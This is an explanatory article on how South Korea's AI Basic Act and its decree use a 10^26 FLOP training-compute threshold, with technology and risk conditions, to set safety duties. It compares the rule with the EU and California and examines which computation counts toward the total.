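# Training-compute criteria in South Korea's AI Basic Act and in laws and bills outside the EU and US

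## Training compute and the layers of Korean law

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Most of it supports the Korean AI industry, but it also places some duties on companies. Article 32 requires safety measures for a narrow class of AI systems, which a presidential decree defines mainly by the computation used in training, with a threshold of at least 10^26 floating-point operations. The European Union and California have put similar numbers into law, and other governments have adopted, considered or passed over the same kind of test.

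English writers call the statute either the "Basic Act" or the "Framework Act". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) titled its translation *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, though the translator notes that "Basic Act" is closer to the Korean.

### Counting the work of training

A developer trains a model by running it on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The chips do this by adding and multiplying real numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips performs it. The difference is the same as between kilometres and kilometres per hour.

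Developers and outside analysts usually estimate the total, in one of two ways. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they use

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The formula fits dense transformers, meaning language models of the now standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. The six has a simple origin. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter accounts for about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so two operations plus four make six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the Korean threshold. With the same number of parameters,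 the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

This formula is approximate. It leaves out some of the compute used to process long texts, and it overstates the compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, analysts count only the active parameters.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

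Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose the developer trains the same model on 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. The cluster performs 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second. After 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds, the total is again 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

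The two estimates in this example match by design. In real runs they can differ, because the hardware estimate may include work that the other formula leaves out, such as steps that the developer repeats after a crash. A chip runs faster with less precise numbers, so an analyst who takes the peak speed from the wrong line of the manufacturer's data sheet can easily be off by a factor of two. Neither formula determines which runs to count. Whether to include later fine-tuning, for instance, is a legal question.

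### Why 10^26 is not a speed

"FLOPs" is often just the plural of "floating-point operation", while "FLOPS" usually means operations per second. Many writers confuse the two, and several English accounts of the Korean rule therefore describe the threshold as a speed. Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, gives the benchmark as 10^26 operations per second, as does *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, defines FLOPs in a footnote as a measure of processor speed. One sentence in The Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* spells out the abbreviation with "per second" but then explains it as the total amount of calculation during training.

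The same error appears in an unofficial English translation of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The translation has "per second" in the main text but not in the attachment. The translator may well have introduced the error.

The legal wording contains no unit of time. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives the draft's wording as "cumulative computation used for learning". *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a client briefing by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, uses equivalent Korean words for the decree now in force.

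The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a cumulative total, and misreading it as a speed makes the rule seem impossible to trigger. One million chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each have a combined peak of 10^21 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, this cluster would reach the threshold in just under three days. To reach a speed of 10^26 FLOP/s, a company would need 100,000 such clusters, or still tens of thousands if the chips were a few times faster. The misreading also confuses the computation a developer used to make a particular model with the capacity of a data centre.

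The correction does not undermine Min's broader complaint. He points out that the Korean figure is ten times the European one and argues that very few models will meet it. The European figure, 10^25, is also a total, so the two are comparable.

Legislators have practical reasons for choosing training compute. A developer has to plan its chips and schedule before a run begins, so it can roughly estimate the total in advance and report it to a regulator. Capability tests have to wait until a model exists. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter, the best tool then available for identifying potentially risky models that deserve further scrutiny. It concludes that thresholds are insufficient alone and recommends research on combining them with capability evaluations or user numbers. Critics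 add that better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

### Act, decree, notice, guideline

A company has to read several legal texts of different rank to find the whole compute rule. The AI Basic Act itself does not contain the number 10^26.

| Layer | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? | Its part in the compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Yes | Article 32 creates the safety duties and leaves the threshold to a decree |
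| Presidential decree (the Enforcement Decree) | The president; the ministry prepares the draft | Yes | Article 24 contains the 10^26 figure and two further conditions |
| Ministerial notice (*gosi*) | Minister of Science and ICT | Yes, within the limits of what the Act or decree delegates | A 2026 draft sets out which computation counts |
| Guideline | Ministry of Science and ICT | No | Explanations and examples |

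The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, a year before it took effect. An Act of this kind sets the main duties and leaves the details to lower-level rules. Under the Korean constitution, the president may issue decrees on matters that an Act delegates, after the cabinet has deliberated on them. In practice, the responsible ministry drafts the decree, which in this case was the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology), or MSIT. MSIT presented a first draft on 8 September 2025, revised it, and held a formal comment period from 12 November to 22 December.

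Ministerial notices rank below the decree. A ministry's instructions to its own staff normally do not bind outsiders, but a notice binds companies when an Act or decree delegates a specific matter to the minister and the notice stays within that delegation. MSIT's guidelines explain how it interprets the law. Departing from them is not in itself a violation, but companies have good reason to follow them because the officials who wrote them also enforce the Act.

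For deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video), the decree requires a label that users can clearly recognise. MSIT's guidelines suggest meeting this requirement in AI-generated video with a logo that stays visible for the whole clip. Commentators sometimes blur the line between the binding requirement and the suggestion. ZwillGen, for example, reports that the guidelines "prescribe" the logo.

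The package that MSIT published in autumn 2025 contained the draft decree, two draft notices and five draft guidelines. In the November draft, Article 23 combined the compute figure with criteria that the minister would announce separately, according to Chambers and Partners. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* accordingly places the additional, risk-based criteria in the draft safety notice. In the final decree the provision is Article 24, and Shin & Kim list all three conditions under it: the compute total, the use of state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on people's fundamental rights. Commentary from 2025 may therefore use the old article number and place the additional criteria in the notice instead of the decree.

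An amendment to the Act has since gone through the same stages. The National Assembly passed it on 30 December 2025. It defines "AI-vulnerable groups" as people who have difficulty using AI products and whose views the state must take into account when it makes policy, but the Act does not specify who they are. According to Shin & Kim's briefing on the resulting changes to the decree, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), MSIT proposed a list in May 2026 that includes job seekers, farmers and fishers, and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. The compute threshold works the same way, in that Parliament created the category and the decree determines what belongs in it.

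### Three regulated areas

The compute rule is one of three sets of duties in the Act. The Korea Herald, reporting on an MSIT briefing in January 2026, listed them as transparency for generative AI, duties for high-impact AI and safety obligations for high-performance AI. Officials call systems under Article 32 "high-performance AI", while Shin & Kim call them "large-scale AI" and ZwillGen calls them "frontier AI". The plainer term *covered system* means an AI system that meets all three conditions of the decree.

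Generative AI produces content such as text, images or video. Article 31 requires companies that offer it to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and to label the output. These duties apply regardless of training compute, so they cover a small image generator as well as a very large language model.

Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on how it is used. In CSET's translation, Article 2 defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in one of the listed fields. These include energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and lending decisions, transport, public services and the assessment of pupils. AI must meet both conditions, so a program in a hospital is not automatically high-impact. A decree may add fields,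 but Min notes that MSIT's first draft added none.

Articles 33 to 35 govern high-impact AI. A company must check in advance whether its product qualifies and can ask MSIT for a ruling, which normally takes 30 days and can be extended once by another 30. If the product qualifies, the company must manage risks, prepare explanations of how the system reaches its results, protect users, keep a human in charge and retain its records for five years. The scope of the category is still disputed. The Korea Herald describes high-impact AI as fully automated systems in critical sectors, but the definition in Article 2 does not mention full automation. The newspaper also reports the government's view that no domestic service yet qualified. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026), a November 2026 news report on confusion over the reach of high-impact AI, relayed the criticism that companies still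 could not tell who bears which duties.

Covered systems come under Article 32, which sits between these two groups in the Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) list of articles for the amended Act. The compute condition concerns how a developer made the system, so the total stays the same whether a customer later uses the product to write poems or to screen job applicants. A model that took 10^22 FLOP to train and scores loan applications can be high-impact, but it used far too little compute to be a covered system. A general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP can be a covered system without working in any of the listed fields, if it also meets the other two conditions.

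Lee notes that a system may be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case its provider must meet both sets of requirements. If a bank used that same large model to decide on loans, Article 32, the high-impact rules and the transparency duties would all apply. These duties may fall on different companies, because the Act distinguishes between AI business operators that develop AI and those that build products or services using someone else's AI.

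Korea and the EU both regulate by application and by technical threshold. Korea's high-impact category is a list of applications, and the EU has a compute threshold of 10^25, according to the attachment to the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release. The Korea Herald therefore overstates the difference when it says that the EU regulates by application while Korea applies technical thresholds.

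## How the AI Basic Act decides which systems are covered

### What Article 32 fixes and what it delegates

Paragraph 1 of Article 32 requires AI business operators to ensure the safety of AI systems whose cumulative training compute meets or exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life cycle, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Paragraph 2 requires them to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Paragraph 3 requires the minister to issue a notice specifying how operators should carry out these two tasks and submit the results.

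The National Assembly therefore made training compute the criterion without setting the threshold. The notice under paragraph 3 concerns how a company complies, and that paragraph gives the minister no role in deciding which systems the article covers.

The Act excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security, regardless of training compute, and the decree specifies which tasks qualify. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI affects users in Korea, so it doesn't matter where a system was trained. Article 32 applies to "AI systems", which CSET's translation of Article 2 defines as systems that infer results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying degrees of autonomy. This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot, a weather forecasting program or software that controls a power grid.

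### The decree's three conditions

Of the three conditions in Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree, the Act mentions only compute. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the English version of the law firm's client briefing, gives them as follows:

1. The system's training used cumulative compute of 10^26 floating-point operations or more.
2. The system applies cutting-edge AI technology.
3. The system is likely to have widespread and significant impacts on fundamental human rights.

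A system must meet all three conditions. ZwillGen reads the decree this way, and so did the ministry (MSIT) when it announced the Act's entry into force, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박* (2026). The test was still the same in November 2026, when Kim Dong-won's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), a ZDNet Korea article on the spread of frontier AI regulation, listed the three conditions.

Summaries of the third condition differ. Shin & Kim mention only fundamental rights, as does the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. ZwillGen and Kim add life and physical safety, which matches the Act's definition of high-impact AI. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the Ministry of Science and ICT listed the rights to life and health first among its examples of fundamental rights for impact assessments. A system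 that endangers lives would therefore meet even the version that mentions only fundamental rights.

The English word "likely" is more of a problem because Kim's article uses *uryeo* (우려), a concern or risk that something may happen. The Act's definition of high-impact AI uses the same word, which CSET translates there as having "the potential" to affect people. A company that relied on "likely" might conclude that a small chance of a disaster does not count, but the Korean word can cover it.

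Many short accounts leave out the second and third conditions. On the day the Act took effect, ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날* (2026) defined high-performance AI as any model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Readers who rely on this definition will overestimate how many systems the rule covers.

### From the September draft to the final text

MSIT's first draft of the decree, of 8 September 2025, followed more than 70 rounds of consultation with companies, academics, civic groups and other ministries. Under Article 23(1) of that draft, a system already had to meet both the compute threshold and further criteria, which the minister would set in a separate notice. According to Chambers, the minister was to take into account the level of AI technology and the degree of risk when setting them.

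Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* described the missing part on the same day, reporting that the safety duty would involve advanced technology and a significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The article mistakenly refers to "training data" instead of compute, and its wording makes the risk criterion look like a separate way to fall under the duty, but both of the later conditions are recognisable in it. The draft safety notice, which contained the criteria, followed on 17 September.

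The November draft kept this arrangement. According to the attachment to MSIT's press release, the ministry could add risk factors even for systems above the threshold, to reflect technological progress and the level of risk. After the comment period, the government announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (MLex, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

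The final decree made one substantive change to the draft of Article 32. It sets out the technology and risk conditions, two of the three, in the decree itself. Under the draft, a minister could have rewritten both by issuing a new notice. Now any change to them has to go through the cabinet as an amendment to the decree.

The move has a good legal basis, whether or not that was MSIT's reason for it. Article 32(1) assigns the standard to a presidential decree, while the notice in Article 32(3) covers methods and submissions. Korea's Constitutional Court allows a decree to pass a delegated matter to a lower-level rule only if the decree itself sets the outline and delegates specific points. A draft that left two of three conditions to "criteria" in a notice, with only a hint about technology and risk, came close to that limit.

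The final version also has a delegation problem. Paragraph 1 of the Act defines the regulated systems by compute alone, and it is doubtful whether the power to set a compute standard includes the power to add conditions unrelated to compute. On a strict reading, the Assembly wanted safety duties for every system above some compute threshold, and the government has exempted some of them without permission. On a more generous reading, the Assembly left the "standard" to the government, which may narrow it to avoid burdening harmless systems. A court may never have to choose between these readings, because the extra conditions only relieve companies of duties, so the companies subject to the rule have no reason to challenge them. Lee makes a related complaint, that the decree added to the confusion by introducing the new term "high-performance" AI alongside the Act's "high-impact" AI.

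### Why MSIT chose 10^26

In its press release, MSIT justifies the figure by citing advances in AI technology and regulatory trends abroad, with the US standard of 10^26 as its example. A note in the attachment lists the European threshold of 10^25 and California's threshold of 10^26.

When MSIT published its first draft, the US threshold of 10^26 operations stood in a revoked executive order and a pending state bill. President Biden's order of October 2023 had required developers to report on models trained with more than that amount of compute, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, one day before the Korean government promulgated the AI Basic Act. Governor Newsom signed the bill, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, three weeks after MSIT published the draft, so by November MSIT could cite a state law.

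Foreign practice alone also cannot explain the choice, because MSIT cited two foreign figures and took the higher. The press release does not estimate how many systems either figure would cover or argue that risks become serious at 10^26 and not at 10^25. The technological reason explains a little more. As developers train larger models, a threshold of 10^25 would soon include many that are no longer exceptional, while 10^26 would limit coverage to the most ambitious projects for longer. The higher threshold also fits the ministry's description of the Act as promoting the industry with the minimum necessary regulation, because it is out of reach for most Korean developers.

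The duty's purpose is also a reason to set the compute threshold high. The duty is aimed at future systems, so the threshold can sit above present ones, provided that MSIT notices when a system reaches it. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행…'미완의 출발'* reports that the government introduced the duty to prevent serious harm to society in case highly advanced AI slips out of human control. At a briefing covered in ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026), Kim Kyung-man, MSIT's head of AI policy, called it a precaution against extremely powerful future AI and said that no AI in Korea or abroad met the standard at the time.

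### How compute works in Korea, the EU and California

Reaching 10^26 FLOP is necessary in Korea but not sufficient. With C for the compute condition, T for the technology condition and R for the risk condition, the decree's test is

covered system = C and T and R

Article 32 applies only to systems that meet all of the criteria. It therefore excludes any system trained with less than 10^26 floating-point operations, however dangerous, and any system above that threshold that poses no broad and serious risk.

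The EU's AI Act uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. Article 51 covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and classifies some of them as models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission is not convinced, the duties for models with systemic risk apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as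 benchmark results and the number of users.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model, roughly the equivalent of the EU's general-purpose model, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. If the company and its affiliates together had annual revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties. A company is still covered by these definitions if it shows that its model is harmless.

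| | Korea | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | At least 10^26 | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Applies to | Any AI system | General-purpose AI models | Foundation models |
| Effect of reaching or passing the figure | The system meets one of three conditions | The law presumes high-impact capabilities | The model is a frontier model |
| Way out for a company above the figure | Either of the other conditions fails | The company persuades the Commission | None, but smaller companies have fewer duties |
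| Can the authority add a model below the figure? | No | Yes | No |

If a developer found a much better training method and used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to build the most capable language model in the world, it would have to notify the Commission in the EU. The model would fall outside the rules in Korea and California, because its training compute would be half their threshold. If the developer had used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU presumption would not apply either, but the Commission could still designate the model.

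A system trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that only forecasts the weather falls outside the European and Californian rules, because their definitions of a covered model require more generality. Korea's Article 32 has no such requirement, so the system meets the compute condition and probably the technology condition too. Whether it is covered then depends on the third condition, an assessment of risk. A developer could argue that forecasts do not threaten anyone's rights, while an official could reply that a missed typhoon warning leads to deaths across a whole region.

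Company size matters only in California. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a leading general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would have the basic duties there, but the full duties in the EU unless it rebutted the presumption. In Korea, it would be in the same position as the largest American developers.

Min compares the Korean and European figures but not the structure of the two rules. Korea chose the higher figure and added two conditions, each of which can only reduce the number of systems covered. MSIT is right that its figure follows the American one, but a model can be a frontier model in California and still not be subject to the Korean duty.

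*Training Compute Thresholds* describes a compute threshold as a filter that identifies models for further scrutiny, and advises against relying on compute alone. Korea seems to follow that advice by adding other criteria, but models that pass its compute threshold receive no further scrutiny at that stage. The EU is closer to the paper's approach, because a company whose model passes the EU's threshold must contact the Commission, which then looks at the model.

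The Korean test also lacks part of the practical advantage of compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. A developer often cannot tell how much a model might harm people until after training and testing. If the duty depends on that judgement, a company may discover only at the end of development that it should have managed risks from the beginning.

### What counts as state of the art

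The technology condition seems to require that a system be at the frontier. It may add little for now, because a company that uses 10^26 FLOP to train one model is unlikely to use outdated methods. The condition will matter more as chips improve and training runs of that size become common, because systems behind the frontier could then fall outside the rule even if they exceed the compute threshold. It could therefore keep the rule focused on the frontier without a change to the threshold.

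How well this works depends on whether the condition refers to the technology at the time of training or to current technology. A company might train a leading system with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 that millions of people still use in 2029, when the best systems are far ahead. The system would remain covered under the first reading but not under the second, even though its abilities and users had not changed. Shin & Kim's wording, a system that "applies" cutting-edge technology, fits both readings. The second fits the purpose of the duty less well, because a system that could cause serious harm can still do so after a rival builds a better one.

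It is also unclear what has to be state of the art. The EU compares capabilities, so a model qualifies by matching the best models, whatever methods the developer used. The Korean decree refers to technology, and Article 2 of the Act defines "AI technology" as the hardware, software or application technologies necessary to implement AI. On that definition, a mediocre model trained on the newest chips might qualify, while the developer of an excellent model could argue that it doesn't qualify because it only applies long-published methods at greater scale. The government could avoid both results by writing a comparison of capabilities into the decree. Until it does, it is safest for a company to assume that a system that competes with the best ones meets the condition.

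### What counts as broad and serious impact

The risk condition resembles the definition of high-impact AI, but it drops the list of fields, such as energy and lending, and requires the impact to be broad as well as serious. A scoring program that ruins the credit of a few hundred people, for example, has a serious impact but hardly a broad one. The condition sets no threshold for the number of users, amount of damage or probability of harm that a company could check its system against.

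MSIT has explained in more detail which systems count as high-impact AI than which count as high-performance AI. Under the September draft of the decree, the minister had to consider a system's area of use, the extent, severity and frequency of risks to fundamental rights, and the particular features of the field. According to ZwillGen, the guidelines add a two-step test with criteria and examples for each sector. For high-performance AI, ZwillGen lists only the three conditions and then describes the duties.

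The guidance on high-impact AI is poorly suited to deciding whether Article 32 covers a company's system. MSIT generally does not treat a system as high-impact if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. Under Article 32, the same reasoning would exclude almost every chatbot, since a person normally reads the answer before acting on it. But the government wrote Article 32 with loss of control in mind, and a human reader does not remove dangers such as a system acting on its own or helping a malicious user.

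The condition is also somewhat circular. A developer has to assess its system's risks to find out whether the system poses a broad and serious risk, and if it does, the first task Article 32 imposes is risk assessment. A careful company will assess the risks anyway and can use the result for both purposes, but a less careful one can decide after a quick look that the condition does not apply, and it then has no duty under Article 32 to look more closely.

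Korean companies have also criticised the rule. In ZDNet Korea's report from the first day of the Act, one industry representative objected that a model above 10^26 FLOP is not always dangerous and that the government needed another criterion to complement compute. This objection doesn't apply to the decree, because the decree has two other criteria and MSIT told the newspaper that compute was not an absolute standard. Another representative made the stronger point that, although the government had promised to consider various grounds when judging a model's risk, nobody knew how it would do so, and companies might lose the will to develop such models. It is hard to address both complaints at once, because the extra conditions that exclude some harmless systems also make the rule less predictable than one based on compute alone.

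김 and 오마르 (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, argue that compute thresholds and similar procedural rules add paperwork without making companies more accountable. Requiring a system to meet every condition, not just the compute threshold, only partly answers that criticism. Fewer companies will have to submit anything, but each company with a system above 10^26 FLOP still needs lawyers and engineers to work out whether the other conditions apply.

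### Who decides

The developer makes the initial decision about whether its AI meets the criteria. This is implied by ZwillGen's statement that the developer must submit its safety documents to MSIT within three months of making that decision.

The Act provides for an official ruling only on high-impact status, under Article 33, and ZwillGen notes that even this ruling does not bind the courts. Shin & Kim's list of tasks for foreign companies' domestic representatives includes submitting safety results for large-scale AI and requesting decisions on high-impact status, but not requesting decisions on large-scale status. A company in doubt can get confidential, even anonymous, advice from MSIT's help desk, but this advice is not a formal ruling.

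MSIT can disagree with a company afterwards, demand data, inspect the business and issue a corrective order. A company that objects can go to court. But during the grace period of at least one year from January 2026, the ministry investigates only in very exceptional cases, such as a loss of life or human rights violations. Official decisions on what "state of the art" or "broad and serious" means are therefore unlikely before 2027.

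Kim Kyung-man's remarks at the January briefing leave some doubt about how MSIT would approach such a case. He said the ministry would judge high-performance status by considering compute, the level of technology and other conditions together. In an overall assessment, a very high risk might make up for technology that is slightly behind. The decree does not allow this, because a system must meet every condition to be covered.

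The bigger weakness is that MSIT may not hear about the difficult cases. A developer that trains a system with 3 × 10^26 FLOP but decides that it doesn't meet the risk condition has nothing to submit under Article 32. In the EU, the same developer would have to notify the Commission first and argue its case afterwards. Self-assessment also compounds mistakes. Suppose that developers know their compute exactly and, when a system meets the other two conditions, recognise each with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other. They would then identify only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the systems that the decree covers. These figures are invented, and real errors would not be independent, but developers also have an interest in concluding that their systems are not covered. A duty to report every system above 10^26 FLOP, with the company's reasons if it considers the system exempt, would close most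 of this gap without extending the safety duties to more systems.

A bill that Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other members introduced on 3 August 2026 would allow the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The Assembly wrote Article 32 for powerful systems, but the sponsors argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks adequate safety management for high-risk models. The new power would resemble the Commission's and, depending on its final wording, could cover a dangerous model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

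## Which computation counts toward the Korean threshold

The decree sets the compute condition at 10^26 floating-point operations, but a developer also needs to know which operations count. Training a modern model involves much work before and after the main run, and what is included determines whether a system near the threshold meets the condition. MSIT proposed a counting rule in 2026, in Article 3(2) of a draft notice on how companies should carry out the Article 32 duties.

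The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, filed comments on the draft on 24 August 2026. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) quotes the rule as counting "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model for a task or style. Developers may leave out "computation that made no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities". BSA shortens this exclusion with an ellipsis in both the English and Korean versions of its comments, so the omitted text may contain a condition or an example that changes what the exclusion covers.

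### A draft, and what binds in the meantime

The counting rule was not in force in August 2026. BSA asked MSIT to defer it, and said the notice would add another layer to the Act, the decree and the non-binding guidelines that address Article 32. In the title of the Korean version of its comments, BSA also calls the document a *jejeongan* (제정안), a draft of a new rule, rather than a *gaejeongan* (개정안), a draft amendment. The draft safety notice of September 2025 had therefore evidently not taken effect, although Dong-Ilbo's *1월 22일 시행 예정되는 'AI 기본법', 기업들은 준비됐나* (2026) reported a week before the Act came into force that the government planned to publish the detailed notices at the same time as the Act took effect.

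MSIT may have issued the notice since August, but this is unconfirmed. Kim Dong-won's article of 14 November 2026 explains the Korean duty using the Act and the decree's three conditions, and does not mention a notice. On the public record, then, Article 32 of the Act and Article 24 of the decree are the texts that bind companies today. They base the threshold on the cumulative compute used for training and do not include the draft's wording on preprocessing, fine-tuning and exclusions.

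In the September 2025 package, MSIT had dealt with counting in a guideline on high-performance AI, separate from the draft notice. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), a Korean law firm's summary, describes a draft notice on who is covered and how to carry out the Article 32 duties. The guideline covered when a company should assess its cumulative compute, which components to include and how to calculate them. The 2026 draft would thus move the basic rule on components from a guideline to a notice, much as the final decree took over the technology and risk conditions from the draft notice.

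This would make the rule binding only if the minister has the power to issue it. A rule on what to count affects which systems exceed the threshold, so under Article 32(1) it arguably belongs in the decree and not in a notice on how companies comply. A company that reached 10^26 FLOP only because preprocessing was counted could argue that preparing data is not training, and that a notice cannot extend the decree beyond its wording. MSIT could reply that it is only explaining what the decree already means, but a court could then interpret the decree for itself. The exclusion is easier to defend because, like the decree's extra conditions, it only relieves companies of duties.

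BSA also complains that MSIT has not explained how the notice would fit with its existing guidelines on the safety duties. While the notice is a draft, those guidelines remain the ministry's working explanation of how to count compute.

### From raw data to finished model

The table applies the wording that BSA quotes to the usual stages of development. MSIT's guideline may settle some of the open cases, but it is not binding.

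| Stage | What the developer does | Under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes duplicates, errors and poor text from the training data | Counts; the rule names preprocessing |
| Synthetic data | Uses another model to write training material | Probably counts, though the rule does not name it |
| Pretraining | Trains the new model on the main body of data | Counts |
| Abandoned run | Stops a training run and discards the result | Training-related, but probably excludable |
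| Small experiments | Trains small models to choose settings for the large one | Open |
| Reinforcement learning | Lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well | Counts; useless attempts are open |
| Distillation | Trains a model to imitate a larger one | The imitator's training counts; the larger model's own training is open |
| Merging | Combines the parameters of several trained models | The merging counts; how to add up the earlier training is open |

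Much of data cleaning adds little to the total even though preprocessing counts. A program that looks for duplicate pages mostly compares strings of characters, which takes few floating-point operations. The cost rises when a developer uses a language model to judge the quality of each page. Running a model requires only the forward pass, which accounts for two of the six operations in the training formula, so

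compute for running a model ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A filter with 1 billion parameters that reads 50 trillion tokens uses about 10^23 FLOP, or 0.1% of the threshold. With 70 billion parameters, it would use 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7%. Developers often train several models on the same cleaned data, and the quoted wording leaves unclear whether all of the computation used for cleaning counts toward each model's total or only a share of it.

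The same formula gives the compute used to generate synthetic data. A model with 400 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens of training text. This work fits the broader phrase "training-related computation" because it has no purpose other than training, though it is hardly "preprocessing", since the data did not exist before. The exclusion becomes important if the developer generates ten versions of every passage and keeps the best. The total is then 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40% of the threshold, and nine tenths of it went into text that was not used to train the new model. The better view is that those nine tenths count, since the surviving passage is good because the developer had ten to choose from, although a developer could call them useless. A developer that buys or downloads synthetic text from someone else may be unable to find out how much compute was used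 to generate it.

Nobody disputes that pretraining counts, but some of its operations do not directly advance the model. After a crash, the developer returns to the last saved copy and repeats the lost steps. Suppose the chips performed 1.03 × 10^26 operations during a run, and 5% of them were in steps lost to crashes. Without those steps, the total falls to about 9.8 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The lost steps seem a clear case for the exclusion, because nothing from them survives in the model.

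Recomputation is harder to classify. To save memory, a developer can have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, the work rises from about six operations per parameter per token to eight. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the standard formula then takes about 1.07 × 10^26 on the hardware. The repeated calculations don't change what the model learns, but the developer could not have trained it on those chips without them. Whether the model reaches the threshold could therefore depend on whether these calculations made a "substantial contribution".

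An abandoned run is easier to exclude if the developer restarts from scratch. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a run that fails, then trains the final model with 7 × 10^25. Together the runs exceed the threshold, but the final model contains nothing from the failed run. If the company instead resumes from a copy saved halfway through the failed run, the first half contributed to the final model and only the second half might be excluded. If learning from a failed run, for instance which settings make training unstable, were enough to make it count, almost nothing could be excluded, because competent engineers learn something from most mistakes.

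Small experiments raise this problem more strongly, since developers run them only to learn. Two hundred test models at an average of 10^23 FLOP add up to 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. None of their parameters end up in the large model, and the decree refers to the compute used to train the system in question, which suggests leaving the experiments out. But the draft's phrase "training-related" covers more than the training run itself, and an experiment that reveals a better training recipe can improve the final model more than a lot of extra pretraining would. Applied strictly, the exclusion would even have the developer count the experiments that worked and leave out those that failed.

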